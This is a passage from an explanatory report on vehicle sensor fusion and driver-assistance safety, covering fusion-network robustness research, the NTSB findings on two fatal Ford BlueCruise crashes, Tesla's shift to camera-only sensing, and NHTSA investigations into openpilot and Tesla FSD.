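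Results in simulated weather are more favourable. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, snow cut one camera-only network from 34.7 to 5.1 mAP, but the fused network BEVFusion fell only from 68.5 to 62.8. BEVFusion also beat the lidar-only network CenterPoint by 7 to 10 points in snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. FUTR3D, another fused network, beat CenterPoint by 5 points in clear conditions but trailed it by 3 in snow. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that conflict between sensors reduces safety. FUTR3D's result in snow is consistent with his argument but BEVFusion's is not, so the outcome depends on how the software combines the data.

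The sensor that matters most also varies. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that deliberately corrupting the camera data badly hurt the performance of the networks it tested, while corrupting the radar data usually did less harm. In the Delft tests, removing the radar was far worse than removing the camera. The networks and faults differed, so neither result shows that either sensor is more important in general.

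### Which training methods help

The simplest remedy is to hide one sensor at random during training, so the network also learns to work with the other alone. Essl and colleagues retrained the later layers of BEVFusion on a mixture of camera-only, lidar-only and combined data. The lidar-only score rose from 56.4 to 64.5 and the camera-only score from 1.1 to 20.0, and mAP did not fall when both sensors worked. The camera-only score was still well below the 35 scored by UniBEV, a network designed for missing sensors, perhaps because the retraining was brief and left the earlier layers unchanged.

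Training with missing data helped much less when the data was corrupted. Across five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, the retrained network kept an average of 76.8% of its normal detection score, compared with 74.9% for the original network. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern. When simulated mud covered parts of the camera images, MoME, which was trained with sensors missing, scored 65.6, while SparseFusion, which can't work at all without lidar, scored 67.2.

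Networks also seem to need training on bad data. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) combines a camera with reports of object positions sent by radio from outside the car. A network trained on perfect reports had a detection score of only 0.02 out of 1 when the reports contained large errors. Networks trained on noisy reports mostly scored close to or above the camera alone, because they had learned to give poor reports less weight. A camera and radar network trained with a little noise still scored 0.49 under the largest errors.

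Another approach is to build separate camera, lidar and combined detectors and choose among them for each object. When Park and colleagues took the most confident detector, mAP fell from 70.3 to 33.4, because confidence scores from separately trained detectors aren't comparable. Training another component to choose raised mAP to 71.2. That component had learned to recognise a missing sensor, and sent 92% of objects to the camera detector when lidar was missing. Fog made almost no difference to its choices, and it sent 99% of objects to the combined detector in those conditions.

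Zhao and colleagues added an estimate of the overall driving conditions to a similar design, and report that it beat the next best network, CMT, by 7.8 points in fog. But they give CMT's score in fog as 61.4, while Park and colleagues give it as 66.3, which would cut the lead to 2.9. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns against comparing published scores directly, since papers differ in how they create faults, how severe the faults are and how they calculate the results.

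A car can give a less reliable sensor less weight instead of ignoring it entirely. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a camera and lidar network that does this with unreliable image features. When sensors failed, its score for labeling the whole scene fell by 1.2 points, compared with about 5 for an earlier network. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, apply the idea to parts of an image, since a water droplet may spoil one patch and leave the rest usable. They train their network on simulated faults and maps of exactly where each fault lies. In simulation, it drove better than the networks they compared it with, whether the camera, the lidar or both were faulty.

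None of these methods helps when both sensors stop at once. Li, Ma and Li (2026) simulated this in *ModalPatch* by dropping each sensor's data at random. At a 50% drop rate, both were missing a quarter of the time, and CMT's mAP fell from 70.1 to 27.2. Their remedy predicts the missing features from the previous six frames, much as a Kalman filter predicts an object's position. It raised CMT's score to 44.2 but BEVFusion's only from 27.7 to 31.4. Prediction also can't reveal a pedestrian who first steps into view while both sensors are out.

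## Why did cars with both radar and camera hit stopped vehicles?

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stopped cars at motorway speed eight days apart in early 2024, and three people died. Both Fords had a forward radar and a camera, and both were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked. The NTSB published its report on the two crashes in March 2026.

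The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. A Ford travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone struck a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, and a driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 m away, 12 seconds before reaching it. Bulb filaments and police video suggest that at least some of the Honda's rear lights were on.

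The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Ford travelling at 72 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. The crash killed the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of the car, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside it.

Only the Philadelphia car recorded what its forward sensors detected. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have recorded this stored nothing about the crash, and Ford thinks a sudden loss of power may be the reason. Data from that car's other modules show only that AEB was switched on and never requested braking.

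### What each feature needed before it would act

Three features in the Ford could respond to a vehicle ahead, and each had its own rule.

| Feature | Evidence required | Response to a stopped vehicle at high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | Combined camera and radar data, or radar alone if the object was moving | Possible up to the car's top speed |
| AEB | Combined camera and radar data at the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5 | Possible up to the car's top speed |
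| Adaptive cruise control | Sensors had to judge the object a hazard | None above 65 mph if the sensors had never seen the vehicle moving |

The cruise control could still respond to a stopped car if the sensors had followed it as it slowed and stopped in a queue. If the car had already stopped when it came into range, the cruise control classed it as a stationary object, like a bridge.

Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph, so their cruise control would not have slowed for the stopped cars even if the sensors had detected them perfectly. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph drivers could take their hands off the wheel while the cruise control would not slow for any vehicle that had been stationary since it came into range. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention the 65 mph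 cutoff.

That left AEB as the only feature that could have braked for the stopped cars. Drivers could switch AEB off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, but neither of these drivers had switched it off.

### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia car's module saved a reading every 0.2 seconds for the final two seconds. The table lists these readings with the Ford's approximate distance from the Elantra, calculated from its speed.

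| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | What the combined camera and radar system reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, 4.7 m to the right |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, 5.1 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead |
| Last 0.2 s | Under 6 m | A stationary vehicle; the system requested a collision warning |

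The confidence level was 0 in every reading, and the system never requested braking. Nobody knows whether the warning reached the driver, because the module records requests but not whether the car carries them out.

The NTSB thinks the moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The camera system reported no threat at any point, so the detection at 0.4 seconds was most likely a radar echo. The investigators add that a radar signal alone "may not" have been enough to trigger emergency braking.

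If they are right, the rule requiring the sensors to agree worked as designed, and the camera's miss was enough to prevent braking. But the late detection mattered more than the rule. Under the NTSB's assumptions of braking at 1 g after a 0.2-second build-up, a car travelling at 72 mph needs about 59 m to stop, so the Ford would have had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before impact. Even if Ford had let the radar alone trigger AEB, braking from the moment of detection would have reduced the impact speed only to about 66 mph.

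A looser rule could have prevented the crash only if the radar had picked up the Elantra much earlier, and the data can't show whether it did. The module records only the vehicle that the system classifies as ahead in the same lane. "No vehicle" could mean that the radar received no usable echo, or that the software discarded one as background.

The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra at first. Because the record covers only two seconds, the NTSB couldn't tell when the Genesis changed lanes. But two seconds before impact, the Genesis was in the next lane and about 7 m beyond the Elantra, so it wasn't blocking the view during the six readings that showed no vehicle.

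Nothing was covering the camera either. An image it saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 m away, with what appears to be a person beside it, and the system reported no blockage. Investigators found no sign of a broken sensor, so this looks like the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers, in which working equipment misperceives the scene.

### Why Ford chose these rules

Ford told the NTSB that it set the 65 mph cutoff because of false alarms. The sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. According to Ford, the risk of selecting the wrong object grows with distance, and a faster car has to decide from farther away.

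At a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s², a car needs about 140 m to stop from 65 mph and about 187 m from 75 mph. At 187 m, a motorway lane is only about one degree wide as seen from the car, so a small error in the measured direction can make a roadside sign appear to be in the car's path. On a curve, the software also has to predict where the lane goes.

AEB required more evidence than the warning did because needless braking does more harm than a needless chime. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or block emergency braking for a stationary object if only the radar has detected it.

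Ford also argued that the whole industry had this problem. It said it would not expect current AEB systems that combine radar and camera data to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle under such conditions. It listed high speed, darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles among the difficulties, most of which were present in both crashes.

Ford has an interest in this view, and the NTSB did not test it on other cars. The agency instead compared the crashes with existing safety tests and concluded that the circumstances were "likely" outside the capabilities of the Fords' warning and braking systems. NHTSA was more optimistic about the technology. When it proposed a national AEB standard in 2023, it said its 2020 research had shown that testing at higher speeds was practicable.

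Even if Ford was right about the sensors, false alarms are a reason to limit automatic braking, but they don't justify allowing hands-free driving at speeds where the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. Ford could have kept the cutoff and limited hands-free driving to 65 mph. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. It also asked Ford to require AEB to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

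### What the drivers were doing

With the cruise control ruled out and AEB inactive, only the drivers could have prevented the crashes. The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car warned him twice in the last 30 seconds before the crash to look at the road. He glanced ahead three times in the final five seconds. The NTSB puts the total length of those glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The monitoring system still classed him as attentive because a 0.2-second glance was enough to reset its timer.

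The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found THC, although nobody documented when the sample was taken. Two seconds before impact, the driver-facing camera photographed her holding what looked like a phone above the steering wheel. Because it was roughly in line with the road, the monitoring system recorded her as looking ahead for the full five seconds before impact.

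In both cases the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. In San Antonio it attributed that failure to distraction, probably by the navigation system, and overreliance on the automation. The partial automation system, including AEB, could not detect and respond to the Honda, and the NTSB listed this and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why the car had stopped there.

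The agency blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis; distraction, probably by the phone; and overreliance on and misuse of the automation. The contributing factors it cited were the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to integrate its speed management properly with BlueCruise.

The Philadelphia finding doesn't list the sensors' failure to detect the Elantra as a contributing factor, although this is the crash for which sensor data survive. Its emphasis on speed is understandable, because at 45 mph a driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra for almost eight seconds instead of five, and AEB had performed well in tests at that speed.

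Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control could adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise worked without it. Drivers could also set the feature to exceed the detected limit by up to 20 mph. That would have allowed 65 mph if the camera had read the work-zone signs, or 75 mph if the system had used its map, which still showed a limit of 55 mph. The car did not record whether the feature was on.

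### Test speeds and crash speeds

The 2022 Mach-E did well in the AEB tests of all three leading safety organisations, but none of them had tested it against a stopped car at close to the speed of these crashes.

| Test or crash | Highest speed towards a stopped car |
|---|---|
| IIHS, AEB | 25 mph |
| NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, AEB | 25 mph |
| NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, collision warning | 45 mph |
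| Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme | 50 mph (80 km/h) |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs nine times the distance to brake from 75 mph as from 25 mph. A system can therefore pass a 25 mph test without being able to recognise a stopped car from as far away as motorway driving requires. IIHS raised its top test speed to 43 mph in 2025. Euro NCAP has added a test in which the car ahead changes lanes to reveal another vehicle, but the test car travels at no more than 56 mph and the revealed vehicle is moving.

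The low test speeds also help explain why AEB has a good record in police reports despite these crashes, since many rear-end crashes happen at speeds much closer to those tested.

### What the new US standard will require

FMVSS 127, the federal standard NHTSA issued in 2024, covers much higher speeds. According to the NTSB, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, AEB must activate before impact, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must slow the car. The NTSB says these requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

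The agency calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (about 45 m) from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. The Philadelphia Ford first reported the Elantra at 15 m, so a compliant system would have to recognise a stopped car from about three times as far away.

Both crashes fall into the faster range, where the benefit is harder to predict. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it also began braking at 146 feet. In a study it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. But a system that braked only an instant before impact would also satisfy the requirement at 74 mph, so the NTSB calls the potential benefit speculative. If the Philadelphia car had been travelling at the work zone's 45 mph limit, the standard would have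 required it to avoid hitting the Elantra.

The compliance date for most vehicles is still 1 September 2029, unless NHTSA adopts its proposed extension. The performance requirements cover collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, so a carmaker could meet them and still design its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above a certain speed.

### The openpilot investigation

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into similar crashes involving openpilot, driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai. The software runs on a device that owners attach to the windscreen and connect to the car's electronics. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles. Two of the crashes killed three people in total,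 and four injured another 11. NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

A car with a comma device may brake using the device's cameras or the car's own radar. The latest device, the comma four, relies on cameras alone, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from a Chinese car-industry publication. Openpilot controls both steering and speed in some cars, but in others it only steers, and the factory-fitted cruise control, which uses radar in most cars, keeps the distance and brakes. The article also notes that a device can be switched on without openpilot controlling the car. Until investigators establish what was controlling the brakes in each crash, the five cases can't show whether cameras alone do worse than cameras with radar.

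Modified software complicates the matter further. *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes what appears to be one of the fatal crashes. In Louisiana in February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 struck an empty police car that had stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two people in the RAV4's back seat. The RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers.

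Comma.ai warns on its website that stopped vehicles in the same lane can affect openpilot's cruise control. The company also limits how hard openpilot can brake, so when openpilot controls the speed, it has to detect a stopped car from farther away than a system that can brake at full force.

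## What happened when Tesla removed radar and ultrasonic sensors?

Tesla sold the same models first with radar and then without it, which allows a closer comparison than other systems that brake using cameras alone, such as Comma.ai's latest device. The Truth About Cars' *Stuck in Reverse?* (2021) reproduces Tesla's announcement that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar from May 2021. Their driver-assistance features would instead use eight cameras and a neural network, which Tesla calls Tesla Vision. The Model S and Model X lost their radar in mid-February 2022, according to Motor Authority. In October 2022 Tesla announced that the Model 3 and Model Y would also lose their 12 ultrasonic parking sensors, and Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach* reported that the Model S and Model X would follow in 2023.

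### How software took over the sensors' work

Tesla made both changes before the replacement software could do everything the old sensors had done.

| Sensor removed | Feature | Restriction at first |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane | Limited to 75 mph, with a longer following distance |
| Radar | Smart Summon, which drives a parked car to its owner | Possibly disabled at delivery |
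| Radar | Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance | Possibly disabled at delivery |
| Ultrasonic | Park Assist, which warns of obstacles below 5 mph | Limited or inactive |
| Ultrasonic | Autopark, Summon and Smart Summon | Limited or inactive |

Tesla promised to restore the features through software updates. Electrek (2022) reported that the 75 mph limit lasted until May 2022, although Motor Authority reported an 80 mph limit when Tesla removed radar from the Model S and Model X.

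Without radar, the software has to judge from changes in the camera image how quickly the gap to the car ahead is closing. If the car's image grows by 2% in a tenth of a second, the gap will close in about 0.1 / 0.02 = 5 seconds, whatever the car's size or distance. This growth is hard to measure precisely for a distant car, whose image may be only 25 pixels wide. A 2% change is then half a pixel, and the software needs several images to measure it reliably. Tesla's neural network learns to make such estimates from video instead of applying a formula.

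For parking, Tesla began using what it calls an occupancy network, which estimates from camera images which parts of the space around the car contain something solid. In Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision on Model 3 & Y*, Tesla says the network has a longer range than ultrasound and can distinguish types of object. But neither the Model 3 nor the Model Y had a front bumper camera at the time, so the software had to rely on earlier images for anything the bonnet hid as the car moved forward. Earlier images can show a kerb, but not a cat that walks in front of the bumper after they were taken.

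No independent organisation appears to have tested parking performance before and after the change. Tesla's own standard for restoring each feature was that it work as well as it did in cars with the sensors.

### Emergency braking before and after

Tesla lost several safety endorsements within weeks of removing radar. *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* (Krisher, 2021) reported that Consumer Reports withdrew its Top Pick status from the affected cars, IIHS withdrew its highest award, and NHTSA stopped listing the cars as having automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning. Nobody had yet tested the camera-only cars, so none of the three had found that the new system performed badly. NHTSA lists a feature only after verifying it or receiving the manufacturer's word that it meets the agency's criteria.

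IIHS has since published results for both versions of the same model in *2021 Tesla Model 3*.

| Test | Speed | Radar and cameras (built before May 2021) | Cameras only (built after April 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 12 and 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Child crossing | 12 mph | Slowed by 3 mph | Avoided |
| Child crossing | 25 mph | Slowed by 5 mph | Avoided |
| Adult crossing | 12 and 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
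| Adult facing along the road | 25 mph | Avoided | Avoided |
| Adult facing along the road | 37 mph | Slowed by 34 mph | Avoided |

Software accounts for at least part of the camera-only car's apparent advantage over the radar car. When IIHS first tested the camera-only car in June 2021, it earned the same ratings as the radar car, including the middle rating, "Advanced", for pedestrians (Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*). By December its pedestrian rating had risen to "Superior" after a software update, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Its sensors hadn't changed. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model Y Regains Top IIHS Top Safety Pick + Status* (2021) took the results as proof that cameras alone did better than cameras with radar, but the radar car had older software.

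Later results were also good. IIHS's *2023 Tesla Model 3* rates the camera-only car "Superior" for pedestrian braking at night. In 2022 the Model Y scored 98% in Euro NCAP's Safety Assist category. Many people had thought this impossible without radar, according to Tesla's *Model Y Earns 5-Star Safety Rating From Euro NCAP*. Euro NCAP wrote that the system "performs remarkably well" at avoiding cars, cyclists and pedestrians, according to CleanTechnica's *The Tesla Model Y Earned Europe’s Highest Safety Score in History* (2022).

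These tests show that a car can brake well without radar at test speeds in clear air. They don't measure what radar would add in fog, dust or low sun, because test organisations avoid those conditions to keep results comparable. PARTS could have compared crashes on real roads, but its data don't include Tesla.

### Complaints about unneeded braking

A car that passes every braking test can still brake when nothing is in its way. Removing radar could have made this false braking either more or less common. Radar echoes from overpasses would no longer be misread as stopped vehicles, but the car would also have no second sensor to correct camera errors.

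Complaints to NHTSA about phantom braking rose after Tesla removed radar. The Washington Post counted at least 107 from November 2021 to January 2022 (about 36 a month), compared with 34 in the previous 22 months (about 1.5 a month), according to techyes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*. The missing radar is only one possible cause, because Tesla was also selling more cars and had withdrawn a software version before the rise.

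NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022, citing 354 complaints of unexpected braking in the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By early May there were 758, according to the agency's letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022). Some 2021 cars were built with radar, so these counts don't isolate the camera-only cars.

NHTSA closed its investigation into unexpected braking in Teslas on 29 June 2026. The case covered 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints from owners, and Tesla had supplied records of 25,731 incidents, some of which also appeared in the complaints (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). None had led to a crash. Reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026 (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). NHTSA judged the hazard to be low because the cars stayed in their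 lanes and didn't slow enough for following traffic to hit them. It also noted that Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem.

If the decline in reports reflects a real improvement, Tesla achieved it without putting radar back. Reports may also have declined because owners got used to the braking or stopped reporting it. Tesla's records contain about 22 incidents for every owner complaint, which suggests that complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly.

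### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk's main argument was that when radar and camera disagree, the software has to choose between them, and the camera is so much more precise that it is "better to double down on vision than do sensor fusion". If the software should use the camera in every conflict, radar can never correct it and only adds false echoes for the software to reject. In the earlier overpass example, one such echo made a correct camera estimate wrong.

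Tesla put a high-resolution radar of its own design in some Model S and Model X cars, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance. The company later abandoned it, arguing that adding radar lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

Tesla also argues that people drive by sight and that engineers design roads for human drivers. Lane markings, traffic lights, brake lights and a police officer's hand signals are all visual, so any self-driving car needs excellent cameras and software that can interpret these signals. If that software becomes as good at driving as a careful person, the car can manage without radar, as people do.

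Using only cameras also simplifies training. Tesla says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. Cars with similar cameras can all contribute examples of rare events to one training set. A network that also used radar would need matching radar data and might need retraining whenever the radar changed. HotHardware's *Tesla Model 3, Model Y Ditch Radar To Adopt Camera-Based 'Tesla Vision'* notes that leaving out radar also lowers the cost of each car.

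Tesla tries to solve the problem of glare with better processing. An ordinary camera discards some of the detail in very bright and very dark areas when it converts its sensor's light readings into a picture for people to look at. In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The general idea is to give the neural network the raw readings, so that it can find a car in an area that would look plain white in the picture.

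The cameras also partly back each other up. In 2024, Tesla recalled cars whose software couldn't detect when the door-pillar camera was blocked. In *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, Tesla argued that the cars could still change lanes safely because other cameras covered much of the same area.

### Replies from supporters of several modalities

Supporters of sensor fusion reply that removing a sensor eliminates the disagreement but not the error. If dust hides a stopped car from the camera, a camera-only system has no conflicting evidence and may continue at full speed. A conflicting radar reading would at least give the software a reason to slow down. The earlier tests of fused networks in simulated snow partly supported each side.

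The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because low sun and fog also cause people to crash. A car that sees only as people do will have trouble in the same conditions. Radar would help in them, and some of Tesla's critics said in 2021 that lidar would too, although fog and snow also impair lidar.

Raw camera readings can reveal detail that ordinary processing discards, but only if light from the object reaches the sensor without overloading it. In thick dust or fog, most of that light never reaches the sensor. Overlapping cameras provide redundancy when mud covers one lens, but they don't help when fog surrounds the car, because they are all the same kind of sensor.

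The cost argument is also weaker than it was in 2021. According to 试驾备忘录, lidar now costs on the order of 1,000 yuan (about $140) in China, where even cars priced at around 100,000 yuan have it. The article also cites an expert at a lidar manufacturer, which has an obvious interest in the matter, who says that unusual road conditions are rare for the industry as a whole but matter a great deal to the driver who meets one.

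Musk may be less opposed to radar than the public debate suggests. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) repeats earlier reports that he overruled Tesla engineers who warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras. He reportedly wrote in a later private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar existed. If so, the dispute was largely about the quality of the radar available at the time, and radar has since improved.

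### Can the car tell when its cameras can't see?

Drivers usually notice fog and slow down. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can recognise such conditions and warn the driver. Despite its name, FSD is partial automation, so the driver is the only backup when the cameras fail. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in the car can take over.

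NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By 18 March 2026, when it published *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had identified nine, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. That day it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. In its opening report for that stage, NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. Once an engineering analysis is finished, according to Electrek (2026), NHTSA either seeks a recall or ends the investigation.

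The investigation centres on Tesla's degradation detection system, software that checks whether glare, fog, dust or something else is impairing the cameras and alerts the driver if so. Tesla introduced it in 2021, when it began to phase out radar. Detecting impairment is difficult because the system relies on the same cameras it is checking, and an image of thin fog can look much like one of an empty grey road.

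The alert also has to come early. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s) towards a stopped vehicle, and its driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car covers 63 m before the driver brakes and 70 m while stopping, so the alert has to come at least 133 m before the stopped vehicle, or just over four seconds away at the car's original speed. A driver who is looking elsewhere would need longer.

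In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the alert came too late or not at all. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis found that if the cars had already had the update, it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. This implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA opened the new stage, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about the updated system as well as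 the original.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wants the related messages, test records and technical reports because it considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document's contents aren't public, and it isn't clear from the title whether it describes a proposal, a test result or something else.

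NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and what evidence Tesla had about the effect on drivers. It asks about every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including whether any of them made the system miss more real hazards.

NHTSA is also examining what drivers believe the system can do. It quotes 15 public statements, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. A driver who believes that statement has less reason to take over when visibility drops.

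Tesla had until 12 August to reply but obtained an extension to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026)). 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as under way on 5 December 2026, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a recall or published findings from this stage.

### What nine crashes can show

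The crashes are good evidence that FSD can lose sight of a vehicle in glare, fog or dust without warning the driver in time. They don't show how often this happens. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles gives about 2.8 per million, but that means little because some owners use FSD every day and others may have tried it only once. Even if the count were complete, the long-run average for the same amount of driving could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 17 crashes, because crash counts vary by chance.

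The count probably isn't complete. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA plans to analyse six more incidents. According to its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), the agency had no owner complaints on file for the case when the new stage began, so it relied on company and media reports. In a separate audit, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) found that Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

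Tesla says that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation.

Measuring the effect of removing radar also requires a comparison group, which Tesla's fleet doesn't provide. The investigation includes cars from as early as 2016, many of them built with radar, but NHTSA describes FSD as relying only on cameras. Comparing today's cars with those of 2020 wouldn't isolate the effect either, because Tesla has since rewritten much of the software and expanded FSD to more drivers and roads. Version 15, released in November 2026, changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather.

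It is also unclear whether radar would have prevented these crashes. If the vehicle ahead was moving, radar would probably have tracked it through fog or glare. If it had stopped, the car might not have braked even if radar detected it, as may have happened in the Ford crash in Philadelphia. NHTSA's summaries don't give the speed of the vehicles ahead.

NHTSA has requested some information from Tesla that would be more useful than a longer list of crashes. The agency asked for the distance at which each sensor detects and identifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone. It also asked for monthly mileage with FSD in use, but calculating a crash rate for fog would require the mileage driven in fog. The public may never see the answers. Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response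 in 2025, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

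## What changes when no driver is watching?

Tesla relies on the driver to notice whatever the car's cameras miss in fog, and every other driver-assistance feature relies on the driver similarly. The driver was the main backup when the Lexus lidar switched off in heavy rain and when Ford's cruise control didn't respond to cars that had already stopped. Unlike a second sensor, a driver can do the whole driving task and doesn't depend on the car's wiring, software or calibration. A driverless system has to replace that backup as well as control the car.

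### What a good crash record leaves open

Crash records leave out the hazards that drivers handle themselves, so they can't show how well a feature would work without a driver. Suppose a driver misses one hazard in 10,000 and a feature catches half of those misses, roughly the share of rear-end crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents. The feature would halve crashes, but it could miss half of all hazards if it drove alone.

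| Who or what is watching | Hazards missed per million |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 100 |
| Driver with the feature | 50 |
| Feature alone, if it catches half of all hazards | 500,000 |
| Feature alone, if it catches every hazard that the driver would have caught | 50 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 10,000 but have the same crash record. Which row is closer to the truth depends on why drivers miss hazards. A driver looking at a phone may miss a stopped car on a clear road, which is no harder for the sensors to detect than any other car. If most misses are like this, the hazards in the crash record are a fair sample of all hazards, and the feature alone would miss close to half of them. If drivers mostly miss hazards in fog or darkness, which also hamper cameras, the feature would probably do better on the hazards drivers don't miss.

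A good crash record therefore doesn't establish that the sensors are sufficient without a driver. To match the assisted driver, the system alone can miss no more than 50 hazards in a million. By the ISO 21448 formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hazards with no misses. The crash record in this example contains only 100 hazards in which the feature's response decided the outcome. A driverless system also has to respond to traffic lights, crossing traffic and a police officer's signals, which a braking feature isn't designed to handle.

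### How dependable is the driver?

Drivers may pay less attention once they can rely on a feature. In the example, the feature's benefit disappears if the driver starts to miss two hazards in 10,000 instead of one. That driver still catches 99.98% of hazards and would be unlikely to notice the change.

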